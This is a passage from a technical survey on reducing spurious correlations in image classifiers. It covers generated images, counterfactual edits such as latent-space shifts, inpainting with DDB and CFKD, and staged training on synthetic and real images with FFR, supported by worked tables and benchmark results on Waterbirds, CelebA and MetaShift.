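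Two objects can also conflict because their usual settings differ. In *DOS*, Byun, Park and colleagues (2025) prompted models for pairs such as a deer and a sea turtle, which people normally photograph on land and in the sea. They counted a picture as a success if it showed both objects without merging them. SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion from 2023, succeeded 46% of the time, and Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, succeeded 78%. On prompts with many objects, the rates were 23% and 70%.

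These failures can create correlations between objects that were requested independently. Suppose a designer requests each of two such objects in half the pictures, independently, and every failure leaves out one of them. A success rate of 46% would give the two objects a correlation of −0.29, and a rate of 78% would give −0.11. In practice, some failures merge the objects instead of dropping one, so the effect on the counts would be smaller.

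Generators have improved, but the problem remained in July 2024, when Zhao, Deng and colleagues retried the teacup. The latest versions of DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion still did poorly unless GPT-4 wrote an elaborate prompt. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues still treat unusual attributes as an unsolved problem, and blame a "common knowledge bias" that ties objects to their usual attributes. But the most recent Stable Diffusion version they discuss is also from 2024, so none of these figures measure the failure rates of generators from 2025 and 2026. A designer can measure a generator's failure rate by checking a sample of its pictures from every combination. A hundred pictures are enough to estimate a failure rate of 40% to within about ten percentage points.

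### How reversion brings the correlation back

For example, a designer requests 1,000 images for each of the four combinations of two bird types and two backgrounds. The generator follows every prompt for the two usual combinations. For the two rare ones, it produces the right bird but puts it on that bird's usual background 40% of the time.

| | Requested | What the pictures show | After discarding failures |
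|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Landbird on water | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Waterbird on land | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Correlation of bird and background | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy of a background-only rule | 50% | 70% | 62.5% |

Bird and background are independent in the prompts but have a correlation of 0.40 in the images, which is higher than the correlation between hair colour and gender in CelebA. In general, the correlation equals the reversion rate, r. Discarding the failed images reduces it only to r/(2 − r), because the rare groups then have fewer images than the others.

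To reach zero, the designer can add images to the rare groups. At a 60% success rate, each rare group needs about 667 more requests to reach 1,000 correct images. Alternatively, the designer can cut the usual groups to 600 images each, which makes the dataset smaller.

Reversion also corrupts the background labels if they come from the prompts. Of the 1,400 pictures that show a waterbird on water, 400 are labeled "land". All 600 pictures of a landbird on water are labeled correctly. A background detector trained on these labels would be less confident about water when a waterbird is present, so its errors would depend on the bird. GroupDRO would have a similar problem, since its rare group would include those 400 ordinary pictures.

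### What an automatic check lets through

The calculation above assumes a perfect check. If the check misses a fifth of the reverted backgrounds, 8 of every 68 accepted pictures in the rare groups show the wrong background. Topping up to 1,000 accepted pictures would leave a correlation of 0.12.

Checks can also reject correct pictures, and are most likely to reject the combinations that the designer needs most. Zhao, Deng and colleagues scored pictures of cola in teacups and in glasses with two automatic methods, one based on CLIP, intended to measure how well a picture matched the words "iced coke". People could see the drink clearly in all the pictures, but the correct teacup pictures got markedly lower scores. A filter with a single threshold would have kept the glasses and thrown out the teacups. The scoring models had learned from similar photographs and probably had the same association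 between cola and glass. Zhao, Deng and colleagues therefore relied mainly on human judges.

Topping up a group corrects the number of pictures in it but not their content. If a check accepts a waterbird in a forest only when the bird is large and sharply drawn, the waterbirds in forests in the final set will be mostly large and sharp.

Style can create the same problem even if the birds and backgrounds are checked perfectly. Huberman and colleagues found that FLUX.1 often drew unusual scenes as cartoons, even when the prompt asked for a photograph. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of each combination of bird and background, and 10% of the pictures with usual combinations and 40% of those with rare ones look like cartoons. Style is then correlated with neither the bird nor the background. Yet among cartoons with a water background, 400 show a landbird and only 100 show a waterbird, so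 a network could learn that water in a cartoon means a landbird. This is the same kind of dependence as in the four-row array with the cloudy sky, and testing one pair of concepts at a time would miss it.

A designer can reduce these effects by using the same generator settings and the same check for every group, and by comparing properties such as object size, sharpness and style across groups. Having people check a sample of both accepted and rejected pictures also helps.

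### Steering a finished generator

Several methods make an existing generator follow unusual prompts without retraining it. Huberman and colleagues use the fact that a generator fixes the layout in its early steps and fills in detail in later steps, which can't undo the layout. When a prompt asks for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the early steps produce a night scene with a moon. In their method, stage-aware prompting, a language model writes substitute prompts. The generator starts with a dog and a bird at midday, which don't conflict with daylight, and switches to the wolf and the bat once the daylight scene is in place.

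This raised FLUX.1's score on the contradictory prompts from 57.2 to 66.2, still well below its score of 93 on simple prompts, which barely changed. It also produced realistic pictures in cases where FLUX.1 alone had drawn cartoons. In the failures that Huberman and colleagues analysed, the usual cause was a badly chosen substitute, but a third of them came from limits of the generator.

The timing of a switch can introduce a new cue. When the program added a snowman late to a desert scene, the snowman came out small because the layout had little room left. If only the rare groups were generated this way, a model could use object size to identify them.

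Jiang and colleagues leave the order of the steps alone and add a term to the guidance formula:

s[ε_θ(z_t, t, c_rare) − ε_θ(z_t, t, c_common)]

For "a hairy octopus", the common prompt is "an octopus". The difference between the two predictions isolates the effect of "hairy", and s sets how strongly to amplify it. Amplifying it too much can damage the object's shape, so the method also generates an ordinary octopus and uses its outline as a guide. The outline may keep the object recognisable, but it also limits the object to a typical shape and pose.

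For scenes with several objects, Byun and colleagues change the encoding of the prompt before generation starts. They add to it the difference between the encodings of prompts that describe two objects as separate and prompts that describe them as mixed. The success rate for objects with conflicting backgrounds rose from 46% to 68.5% with SDXL and from 78% to 85.5% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. On prompts with many objects, SDXL's success rate rose from 23% to 48%. A designer who wants ten independent kinds of object in every picture would still have to discard a large share of the pictures.

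### Training a generator for independence

Changing the generator itself would deal with the cause. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, consider a generator that takes a class label and a list of other attributes. They want it to be accurate when the two are independent, although they are correlated in its training data. The standard remedy gives each training example the weight

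w = P(label) / P(label | attributes)

For Waterbirds, this works out at 14.7 for waterbirds on land, 5.2 for landbirds on water, 0.8 for landbirds on land and 0.3 for waterbirds on water. Earlier methods retrain the whole generator with such weights. Sakurai and Yamanishi start from a finished generator and fine-tune it towards a corrected target:

ε̃ = ε_base + ηw(ε − ε_base)

Here ε_base is the noise that the finished generator predicts, ε is the noise actually added, and η is a step size. If the original predictions are as good as possible, the errors in the bracket average to zero, so mistakes in the weights do no harm. If the predictions are poor but the weights are right, the correction still points in the right direction. Statisticians call an estimate with two such safeguards *doubly robust*.

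In the ideal case, fine-tuning removes a fraction ηw of the generator's error for a combination with weight w. With η = 0.05, it removes 74% of the error for waterbirds on land, 26% for landbirds on water, and 4% and 1% for the two usual combinations. The proof that the error falls requires η to be less than 2 divided by the largest weight, or about 0.14 here. A stronger original correlation lowers this limit.

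The method assumes that every combination occurs in the training data and that the listed attributes account for all the bias between the label and the picture. It can't train a generator to produce a combination missing from the data, and like any other reweighting method, it has only the same 56 waterbirds on land to learn from. Sakurai and Yamanishi report that it matched generators trained from scratch on synthetic data, and that classifiers trained on its output treated different groups more equally. The real data in these tests came from law students and online comments, so it is still unknown whether the correction works for pictures.

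Another idea is to build independence into the way a generator combines concepts. Suppose that, given a picture x, two concepts a and b are independent, so that P(a, b | x) = P(a | x) × P(b | x). Bayes' rule then implies a simple relation between the ideal noise predictions:

ε(x, a, b) = ε(x, a) + ε(x, b) − ε(x, ∅)

A program could then run the generator separately for "waterbird" and "forest" and add up the results, without needing a training picture that shows both. Huberman and colleagues mention existing methods that combine predictions from several prompts in a similar way.

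The assumption is reasonable for a clear picture, where both the bird and the background are visible. It fails while the picture is mostly noise, because neither is visible yet and the type of bird is still a strong clue to the likely background. If most waterbirds in the training images were on water, the prediction for "waterbird" alone also moves the picture towards water. The conflict arises in the early steps, which fix the layout.

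A developer could add a penalty during training for any difference between the two sides of the equation. This would push the generator to separate the bird from its usual background even in the noisy steps. The penalty would work only for concepts the developer had listed, and each further concept would add more pairs. The generator would also have to extrapolate to combinations for which it had few or no examples, so the developer would still need to check the images.

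## Editing and recombining real photographs

A generator prompted for a whole picture of a waterbird in a forest may put the bird on a lake instead. A designer can avoid this by starting with a photograph of a bird in a forest and changing only the bird. The trees, the light and the camera's imperfections are then real, and software generates only the new bird. The result is a *counterfactual image*, a copy of an image with one concept changed and the rest kept as far as possible.

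Such copies can break a correlation in two ways. The following table shows what would happen if a designer made one perfect copy of every training image in Waterbirds, changing either the background or the bird, and added the copies to the originals.

| | Originals | With copies on the other background | With copies showing the other bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,682 | 3,554 |
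| Landbird on water | 184 | 3,682 | 1,241 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1,113 | 3,554 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,113 | 1,241 |
| Correlation of bird and background | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of copy make bird and background independent. Changing the bird also keeps the rest of the picture the same, so every other property appears equally often with both classes, including properties that nobody has listed. Changing the background removes only the correlation between bird and background. But a classifier trained on copies with new birds learns partly from software-drawn birds.

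### Moving through a generator's latent space

Early methods of this kind edited generated pictures. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN), the leading type of image generator before diffusion models, trains two networks against each other. One network, G, turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector z, into a picture G(z), and the other learns to distinguish these pictures from photographs. Small changes to z usually produce small changes in the picture.

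Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, use this property to make pairs of faces. Their example is a classifier for hats, trained on photographs in which people with hats often wear glasses too. The hat is the *target attribute*, and the glasses are the *protected attribute*, which should not affect the answer. The method has six steps:

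1. Train a GAN on the photographs, along with an ordinary classifier for each attribute.
2. Generate 10,000 faces and let the classifiers label them.
3. Fit a hyperplane for each attribute, meaning a flat boundary in the latent space that separates vectors with the attribute from vectors without it. The unit vectors w_t and w_g point straight across the boundaries for target and protected attribute.
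4. Draw a new random vector z and calculate a partner z′ with the same target score and the opposite protected score.
5. Generate both faces and give both the target label that the classifier assigns to the first.
6. Train a new target classifier on the photographs and the pairs together.

The fourth step needs some geometry. The protected score of z is w_g·z + b_g, where b_g is a constant. Moving z against w_g until this score changes sign would remove the glasses. But if hats and glasses are correlated, w_g and w_t point in similar directions, and the same move may remove the hat. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore subtract from w_g its component along w_t. With c = w_g·w_t for the similarity of the two directions, the nearest vector that meets both conditions is

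z′ = z − 2 × (w_g·z + b_g) / (1 − c²) × (w_g − c w_t)

For example, in a two-dimensional space with w_t = (1, 0), w_g = (0.6, 0.8) and both constants zero, the vector (1, 1) has a hat score of 1 and a glasses score of 1.4. Moving straight against w_g until the glasses score is −1.4 gives (−0.68, −1.24). The hat score there is −0.68, so the edit removes the hat as well as the glasses. The formula gives (1, −2.5), which has the same glasses score but keeps the hat score at 1.

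The corrected step is 1/√(1 − c²) times as long as the direct one, which is 1.25 times here and 2.3 times at c = 0.9. Editing strongly correlated attributes therefore takes large steps, which probably change more of the rest of the face.

For their main experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues used CelebA, with gender as the protected attribute, and added 160,000 pairs of generated faces to the 162,770 photographs. Even perfect edits would only weaken the correlation between gender and the other attribute, because the photographs stay in the training set. For blond hair, the correlation would fall from 0.31 to about 0.10, assuming that blond hair is as common among the generated faces as in the photographs.

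They trained classifiers for 26 attributes and measured the gap between men and women in the share of positive images missed. For the 14 attributes that annotators seemed to label the same way for men and women, the average gap fell from 16.7 to 13.9 percentage points. Both figures had 95% intervals of about plus or minus five points. Average precision, a measure of overall accuracy, fell from 83.9% to 83.0%.

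When Ramaswamy and colleagues added only the first face of each pair, the gap was wider than with no generated faces at all. The benefit therefore came from the balance that the pairs provided.

Simple reweighting of the photographs reduced the gap to 5.7 points, compared with 16.7 for the pairs on the same attributes. But it lowered average precision by about two points more than the pairs did and seemed to reverse the bias for some attributes. The pairs did relatively well when at most about 70% of the positive images showed the same gender. With a stronger imbalance, their gap was 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for a method that trains partly separate classifiers for men and women. The hyperplanes were often poor in these cases because the GAN's training data contained few examples of the rare group.

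All these edits changed generated faces. To edit a photograph, a program must first search for a latent vector that reproduces it (*GAN inversion*). Ramaswamy and colleagues tried this and found no appreciable improvement. Their experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used a GAN from 2018 and classified images of 64 × 64 pixels. But any editing method must still change one score while holding another fixed.

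### Cutting pictures apart and recombining them

Cutting and pasting gives more direct control than moving through a latent space. A mask m marks the object with ones and everything else with zeros, and the composite is

x = m × f + (1 − m) × b

where f supplies the object's pixels and b the background. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds in this way, but random choices of f and b would have made bird and background independent.

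*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) builds this formula into an image generator. One part draws the object's shape as a mask, another its texture, and a third the background. Each part takes its own class label, so the network can produce a teapot's shape with a strawberry's texture in front of a beach. A program can sample the three labels independently. A classifier trained on these images has a separate output for each label, so the design does not specify which of the three defines the class.

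*Decompose-and-Compose* (Noohdani et al., 2024) uses an ERM model to estimate which pixels in a photograph matter for its class, then combines those pixels with the remaining parts of a photograph from another class. It needs no group labels for the training images because it treats images with a low loss as members of the common groups.

Decompose-and-Compose uses an already biased model to find the object, which is risky. If the model relied only on water, it would highlight the water, and Decompose-and-Compose would transplant the lake with the label "waterbird". An earlier method, MaskTune, assumes instead that the regions an ERM model relies on are spurious, and covers them up. Neither assumption can hold in every case, but Decompose-and-Compose's better scores suggest that its assumption suits the usual benchmarks. Its worst-group accuracy was 92.3% on Waterbirds and 78.3% on MetaShift,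 against 86.4% and 66.3% for MaskTune.

Some concepts also have no region of their own to cut out. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar point out in *DDB* that Decompose-and-Compose handles spurious objects better than spurious features such as hair length, and criticise the quality of its composites. Yazdan Parast worked on both methods.

Composition can also produce crowded scenes. *SOS* (2025) generates single objects, cuts them out, pastes them into new layouts and adjusts the lighting. It is meant for training object detectors, but the same procedure could fill a scene from a row of a concept table. SPIRE similarly removes objects from COCO photographs and inserts others.

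### Repainting the object with a diffusion model

Instead of pasting in an object from another photograph, a diffusion model can paint a new one to fit the scene. This is *inpainting*. DDB, short for Diffusion Driven Balancing, uses it to put the other class's object into photographs from the common groups:

1. Learn a new word for each class. The program shows Stable Diffusion 20 to 40 photographs of, say, landbirds with prompts that contain an invented word, and adjusts only that word's numerical encoding until the prompts reproduce the photographs. This is *textual inversion*.
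2. Train an ordinary classifier and select the photographs of each class with the lowest loss, most of which should show the usual background.
3. Give a segmentation program the name of the object, such as "bird", and let it produce a mask M.
4. Inpaint the masked region with a prompt that contains the other class's invented word. A photograph of a landbird in a forest becomes one of a waterbird in the same forest.
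5. Discard edits that fail either of two tests.
6. Retrain the classifier on the photographs and the remaining edits, with extra weight on the edits.

Inpainting differs from ordinary generation in where the noise goes. With the notation used earlier for Stable Diffusion, the noisy latent is

z_t = (1 − M) × z₀ + M × (√ᾱ_t z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε)

Outside the mask, the latent stays as it was. The model therefore cannot turn the forest into a lake, whatever it associates with waterbirds.

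The two tests in the fifth step look for different failures. The first compares the classifier's probability for the old class with the average for training photographs of that class, and rejects the edit if the probability has not fallen below this average. Such an edit probably left the object unchanged. The second asks whether the repainted region itself supports the new class. It follows a straight line from the original picture x to the edited picture x′ and adds up the contribution of each pixel k:

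IG_k = (x′_k − x_k) × ∫₀¹ ∂f_new(x + α(x′ − x)) / ∂x′_k dα

Here f_new is the classifier's score for the new class. The sum of IG_k over the mask must exceed a threshold, to reject pictures where the classifier's prediction changed even though the new object was malformed.

Both tests rely on the biased classifier. If it classified birds by their background, even a perfect image of a waterbird in a forest would hardly lower the probability of "landbird", and the first test might discard it. This risk is limited because a network that fits its training set gives nearly every training photograph a probability close to 1, so a small drop is enough to pass.

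The tests removed 41% of the edited landbirds and 35% of the edited waterbirds. On MetaShift they removed three quarters of the images in which a dog had been turned into a cat, because the dog was tiny or missing in many of the photographs. In CelebA, bald people and people with hats caused problems, and the segmentation program sometimes failed to find the hair. Without the tests, worst-group accuracy was 91.3% on Waterbirds, 81.7% on CelebA and 80.6% on MetaShift. The following table gives the results with the tests.

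| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| DISC | 88.7% | not reported | 73.5% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| DDB | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |

DDB's gain on MetaShift is the most convincing. It scored 14 points above ERM and three above the next best method on photographs with natural backgrounds. On Waterbirds, its lead over DFR is only 0.1 points and depends on how many photographs are used to learn each invented word. Yazdan Parast and colleagues got 93.0% with 30 photographs, but 89.9–90.5% with 10, 20 or 40. On CelebA, DFR did better, and DDB lowered average accuracy from 96.0% to 87.3%.

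DDB is poorly suited to CelebA because neither group in the "not blond" class is clearly more common. Of the 12,000 low-loss photographs selected from that class, 6,875 came from the larger group and 5,125 from the smaller, so the classifier's loss did not reliably show which faces needed editing. Changing dark hair to blond adds to a rare group only when the person is a man, because the dataset already has many blond women.

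DDB also leaves some correlation in the training set. On Waterbirds, about 770 new waterbirds on land and 720 new landbirds on water passed the tests. Adding these to the original images lowers the correlation between bird and background from 0.87 to about 0.35. The extra weight in the final step can reduce it further.

### Letting the model's mistakes choose the edits

The methods so far start with an edit that someone has chosen. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) instead searches for the edits that fool the current classifier. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the following procedure:

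1. Take a training image x with label y and the classifier that needs correcting, known as the student.
2. Make a small, realistic change that causes the student to predict the other class.
3. Show both images to a teacher, who decides whether the true class has changed.
4. If it has not, the student has reacted to something irrelevant. Add the edited image to the training set with the original label y.
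5. If it has, discard the edited image.
6. Retrain the student, and repeat the procedure if necessary.

Suppose a student has learned to associate blond hair with make-up. The easiest way to make it answer "blond" for a picture of a dark-haired woman may then be to add make-up. Her hair is still dark, so the teacher labels the edited picture "not blond", and it is added to the training set without anyone having to suspect make-up beforehand. Bender and colleagues found that their edits changed make-up at first and hair colour only after retraining.

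The second step is difficult because following the student's gradient directly often produces faint noise that flips the prediction but means nothing to a person. The editor in CFKD, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), uses a diffusion model to keep the picture realistic and a smoothed copy of the student to guide the search. It is also designed to change one feature at a time, and a different one in each further edit of the same image.

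The choice of editor strongly affects CFKD's results. On Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of breast cancer metastases and healthy tissue, CFKD with the SCE editor raised average accuracy across the four groups from 55.3% to 78.7%. Of three other editors, one left accuracy unchanged and two lowered it, to 48.4% in the worst case. On coloured squares, a human teacher improved the student, but a teacher who gave random answers reduced its accuracy to chance. Random changes made with the same diffusion model but no teacher brought no gain on three of five datasets.

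CFKD can work even when a group is empty. If the photographs include no blond men, DFR and GroupDRO have none to give more weight, but an editor may still produce one by changing another picture. Bender and colleagues found on two artificial tasks that CFKD still worked when the spurious concept matched the class perfectly.

### The 2026 comparison

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other methods on nine datasets, which were variants of five image collections. Each dataset had only 800 training images and 200 validation images, except in the ovarian follicle collection. In the *symmetric* variants, 98% of each class had its usual value of the spurious concept, so the correlation between class and concept was 0.96. In the *asymmetric* variants, 98% of one class had its usual value and the other class was evenly split, for a correlation of about 0.55. Each rare group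 had eight training images.

The other methods were DFR, GroupDRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. The last two use the concept activation vector of the spurious concept. P-ClArC removes that direction from the network's activations, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. All four methods received correct group labels. The table gives the average accuracy across the four groups and the accuracy on the worst group. It includes the best score that any of these four methods achieved.

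| Dataset and spurious concept | Average: before | Best other | CFKD | Worst group: before | Best other | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (symmetric) | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% | 1.8% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| The same (asymmetric) | 68.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% | 12.0% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling faces, watermark (symmetric) | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% | 7.3% | 34.1% | 51.2% |
| The same (asymmetric) | 59.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% | 1.0% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
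| Blond hair, gender (symmetric) | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% | 38.2% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| The same (asymmetric) | 76.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% | 40.6% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
| Camelyon17, hospital's colour cast (symmetric) | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% | 9.2% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| The same (asymmetric) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 75.4% | 42.1% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine datasets, but the highest worst-group accuracy on only four. It failed on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where the average did not change and the worst group lost six points. CFKD helped considerably on the symmetric version, so a general inability to edit tissue images cannot explain the failure. A hospital could not have predicted from the symmetric result that CFKD would lower accuracy for one group of patients. RR-ClArC also failed on the asymmetric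 version, while the simpler DFR and GroupDRO both improved the student.

Several features of the comparison favour CFKD. Its teacher was an *oracle*, a second classifier that Delzer and Bender trained on data without the spurious correlation. Someone with enough such data could use that classifier instead. Without an oracle, a person would have to judge four edits for each of 1,000 images. Delzer and Bender also refitted DFR's last layer on 32 images that the student had already seen and in most cases classified perfectly, which left little to correct. They acknowledge that separate images would probably have improved DFR.

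The study is not an independent replication either. Both researchers also worked on the earlier CFKD paper, and five of the nine average CFKD scores are identical in the two papers.

### How edits go wrong

An editing model trained on photographs with correlated concepts may change one concept while editing another. Ramaswamy and colleagues saw signs of this with arched eyebrows, which CelebA's annotators mostly attribute to women. The ordinary classifier's score for arched eyebrows changed by an average of 0.41 when they tried to produce a man with arched eyebrows, and 0.09 when they tried to produce a woman without them. Either the edits altered the eyebrows or the classifier misjudged unusual faces, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

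If an edit accidentally changes the class of an image, the original label becomes wrong. Suppose a designer edits 1,000 photographs of blond women to show men, and the edits also darken the hair in 300 of them. If every copy keeps the label "blond", 30% of the new images labeled as blond men show men with dark hair. These errors are all in the group that the edits were meant to improve, and enough of these images could teach a classifier to label dark-haired men as blond.

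Checking the copies with an ordinary classifier brings back the problem of biased filters. When Ramaswamy and colleagues removed pairs whose two faces received different target labels, the gap between men and women widened slightly, from 16.1 to 17.4 points on the validation images. A likely reason is that the classifier rejected some correct examples of rare combinations.

Seams can reintroduce the correlation in another form. A pasted bird may have a hard outline or no shadow, and an inpainted one may be smoother than the trees around it. In DDB, nearly all the edited pictures show a rare combination. A network that detected the repainting could therefore learn to apply the background rule to untouched photographs and the opposite rule to edited ones. It would classify both kinds correctly without distinguishing the two classes of bird, but would misclassify an unedited photograph of a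 waterbird in a forest. Such a seam is a *source cue*, a trace that distinguishes synthetic images from real ones. One precaution is to repaint some birds with others of the same class, so that repainting no longer indicates a rare combination.

Masks can also remove evidence that the classifier should use. If a new waterbird has to fit the outline of the landbird it replaces, it will have the same size and pose as that bird. A swan drawn in a sparrow's outline lacks a swan's neck and proportions, and a classifier trained on many such pictures may learn to ignore shape. A looser mask lets the generator draw the right shape, but also lets it repaint some of the background, perhaps with water.

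### Finding the concept to change

The methods differ in what someone has to know before editing. The latent-space method needs labels for the spurious concept. DDB needs only the name of the object that defines the class, although Yazdan Parast and colleagues used group labels on validation images to choose its settings. CFKD needs a teacher who can recognise the class in unusual pictures.

Delzer and Bender tested whether software could supply missing group labels. For each image, *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy) makes a heatmap of the regions that influenced a classifier, then groups similar heatmaps. In principle, one cluster contains the images that the classifier recognised by the object, and another contains those it recognised by the shortcut. A person still has to look at the clusters and decide what they represent.

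SpRAy gave usable labels on five of the nine datasets but worked well only on the artificial squares. On the symmetric version of the smiling faces, it assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the rare group with a bold watermark, but only six of them belonged there. It found no usable groups for gender in the blond-hair task and often sorted the faces by background colour instead. On Camelyon17, it picked out a black bar that happened to appear only in images of healthy tissue.

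The black bar and the background colours may also be spurious correlations that arose by chance in small samples. Editing gender or the hospital's colour cast would leave them in place. Replacing the class object and keeping the rest of the picture could break these correlations too, but cancer cells are much harder to repaint convincingly than birds.

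## Training on synthetic and real images together

Someone with a biased set of photographs and an image generator must decide how many images to generate for each group, and whether to train on them together with the photographs or separately. Adding synthetic images to the rare groups can make class and background independent in the combined set. But class then depends on the combination of background and source (real or synthetic).

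### Two ways of adding images

*Uniform balancing* adds synthetic images until every group is as large as the largest one. *Additive balancing* adds the same number of synthetic images to every group. The largest group in Waterbirds has 3,498 photographs, so uniform balancing requires 9,197 synthetic images in total. The following table shows how each method would divide that many images among the groups.

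| | Original images | Synthetic, uniform | Synthetic, additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0 | about 2,299 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3,314 | about 2,299 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 3,442 | about 2,299 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2,441 | about 2,299 |

The original Waterbirds images are composites, but they count as real here because no generator made them. The next table gives the share of waterbirds on each background.

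| Images | On water | On land | Correlation of bird and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 85.2% | 1.6% | 0.87 |
| All images, uniform balancing | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| All images, additive balancing | 57.5% | 28.9% | 0.29 |
| Synthetic images only, uniform | 42.4% | 100% | −0.58 |
| Synthetic images only, additive | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Additive balancing only dilutes the correlation. Even ten times as many synthetic images would leave 50.9% waterbirds on water and 46.5% on land.

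Uniform balancing removes the overall correlation between bird and background but creates an opposite one among the synthetic images. Every synthetic image on land shows a waterbird, while only 1.6% of the real ones do. As with the repainted birds in DDB, a network that can tell synthetic images from real ones could treat land as a sign of a waterbird in the synthetic images and of a landbird in the real ones. Additive balancing avoids this reversal, but background still predicts bird type in the real images. With either method, a network that used the bird in synthetic images and only the background in real ones would classify 98.3% of the training images correctly but misclassify every real waterbird on land.

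### Why adding images cannot remove the dependence

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that no choice of synthetic images avoids this problem. Let Y be the class, B the background and G the source of an image, real or synthetic. If the real images have a spurious correlation, then for every dataset made by adding synthetic images to them,

P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

The background B and source G together always give some information about the class Y. Adding synthetic images doesn't change the real ones, so P(Y | B, G = real) is still the original P(Y | B). That probability differs between backgrounds, so it cannot equal P(Y) for all of them.

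Qraitem and colleagues give a longer proof that assumes each of two backgrounds is the more common one in some class. The blond-hair task in CelebA fails this condition because women outnumber men among both blond and non-blond faces. The short proof also covers this task, since it requires only a correlation in the real images.

The theorem does not show how much harm follows. It would also apply if someone added 9,197 new photographs and G recorded the year each was taken. That would probably do little harm, because a network could not tell the years apart. With synthetic images, the harm depends on how visible the source is and on whether the network learns to use it before it learns to recognise the bird.

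A generator that closely matches the real images should therefore do less damage. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) reports a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A diffusion model was trained on one part of the collection, and a classifier was trained on the model's images together with photographs from another part. The classifier's accuracy rose with the amount of mixed data when the generated images were close to the real distribution. The experiment did not involve a designated spurious correlation, so it supports only the general point that closeness helps.

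Synthetic images can also differ from photographs without having visible faults. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), classifiers trained on real images of physical trauma found a larger share of the positive cases in about 50 hand-picked synthetic images per generation method than in matched real ones. The synthetic images were apparently easier. If a dataset's rare groups consist mainly of easy synthetic images, a network may learn little about difficult photographs of those groups.

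The theorem also assumes that every image has the same weight. With additive balancing, a developer could sample equally often from all eight combinations of class, background and source, which would make the class independent of the other two. The 56 real waterbirds on land would then appear very often, with the usual risk that the network memorises them. Reweighting cannot fully fix uniform balancing, because it includes no synthetic landbirds on land.

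### Training on one source at a time

Qraitem and colleagues propose to keep the two sources apart. Their method, From Fake to Real (FFR), has two stages:

1. Generate the same number of synthetic images for every group, and train the network on them in the ordinary way.
2. Continue training the same network on the photographs alone, either in the ordinary way or with a method such as GroupDRO.

In the first stage, class and background are independent if the images match their prompts. All images in a stage come from the same source, so the source cannot help predict the class during that stage.

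Qraitem and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and generated the synthetic images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts that named the class and the spurious concept. Every method that used synthetic images received the same number, which was the number needed for uniform balancing. They varied the strength of the correlation between class and spurious concept by discarding photographs from the rare groups. At the strongest level, 99.9% of the photographs in each class had that class's usual value of the spurious concept.

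The following results are for SpuCo Animals, averaged over four levels from 95% to 99.9%. The right-hand column gives each group equal weight.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Synthetic images only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Both together, additive balancing | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Both together, uniform balancing | 59.5% | 75.6% |
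| Photographs, then synthetic images | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Synthetic images, then photographs (FFR) | 72.6% | 83.4% |

FFR also did well with another kind of network, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The transformer was trained to recognise smiles in CelebA-HQ, a collection of higher-quality celebrity portraits, with gender as the spurious concept. Its worst-group accuracy was 54.2% without synthetic images, 60.1% with additive balancing, 64.9% with uniform balancing and 82.8% with FFR.

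Methods that correct for groups reduced FFR's advantage over additive balancing but did not remove it. Averaged over three datasets and all correlation levels, they raised additive balancing's worst-group accuracy from 52.6% to as much as 69.0%. FFR reached 70.3% with ordinary training in both stages, and using GroupDRO or resampling in the second stage added about three points. Qraitem and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to mixing the sources, which doubles the number of groups these methods have to handle.

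### Whether separation explains the gain

The second stage of FFR trains on photographs in which class and background are still correlated. Qraitem and colleagues acknowledge that the network may relearn the shortcut there. Training on synthetic and real images separately removes the source cue during each stage, but it does not remove this correlation. FFR can work only if the network keeps enough of what it learned in the first stage.

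This could happen through the learning rate, which controls how much the network's parameters change at each training step. The rates listed for the second stage of FFR go as low as 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the other ways of using the data. A network trained at 10⁻⁹ hardly changes, so it has little opportunity to relearn the shortcut, but it also learns little from the photographs.

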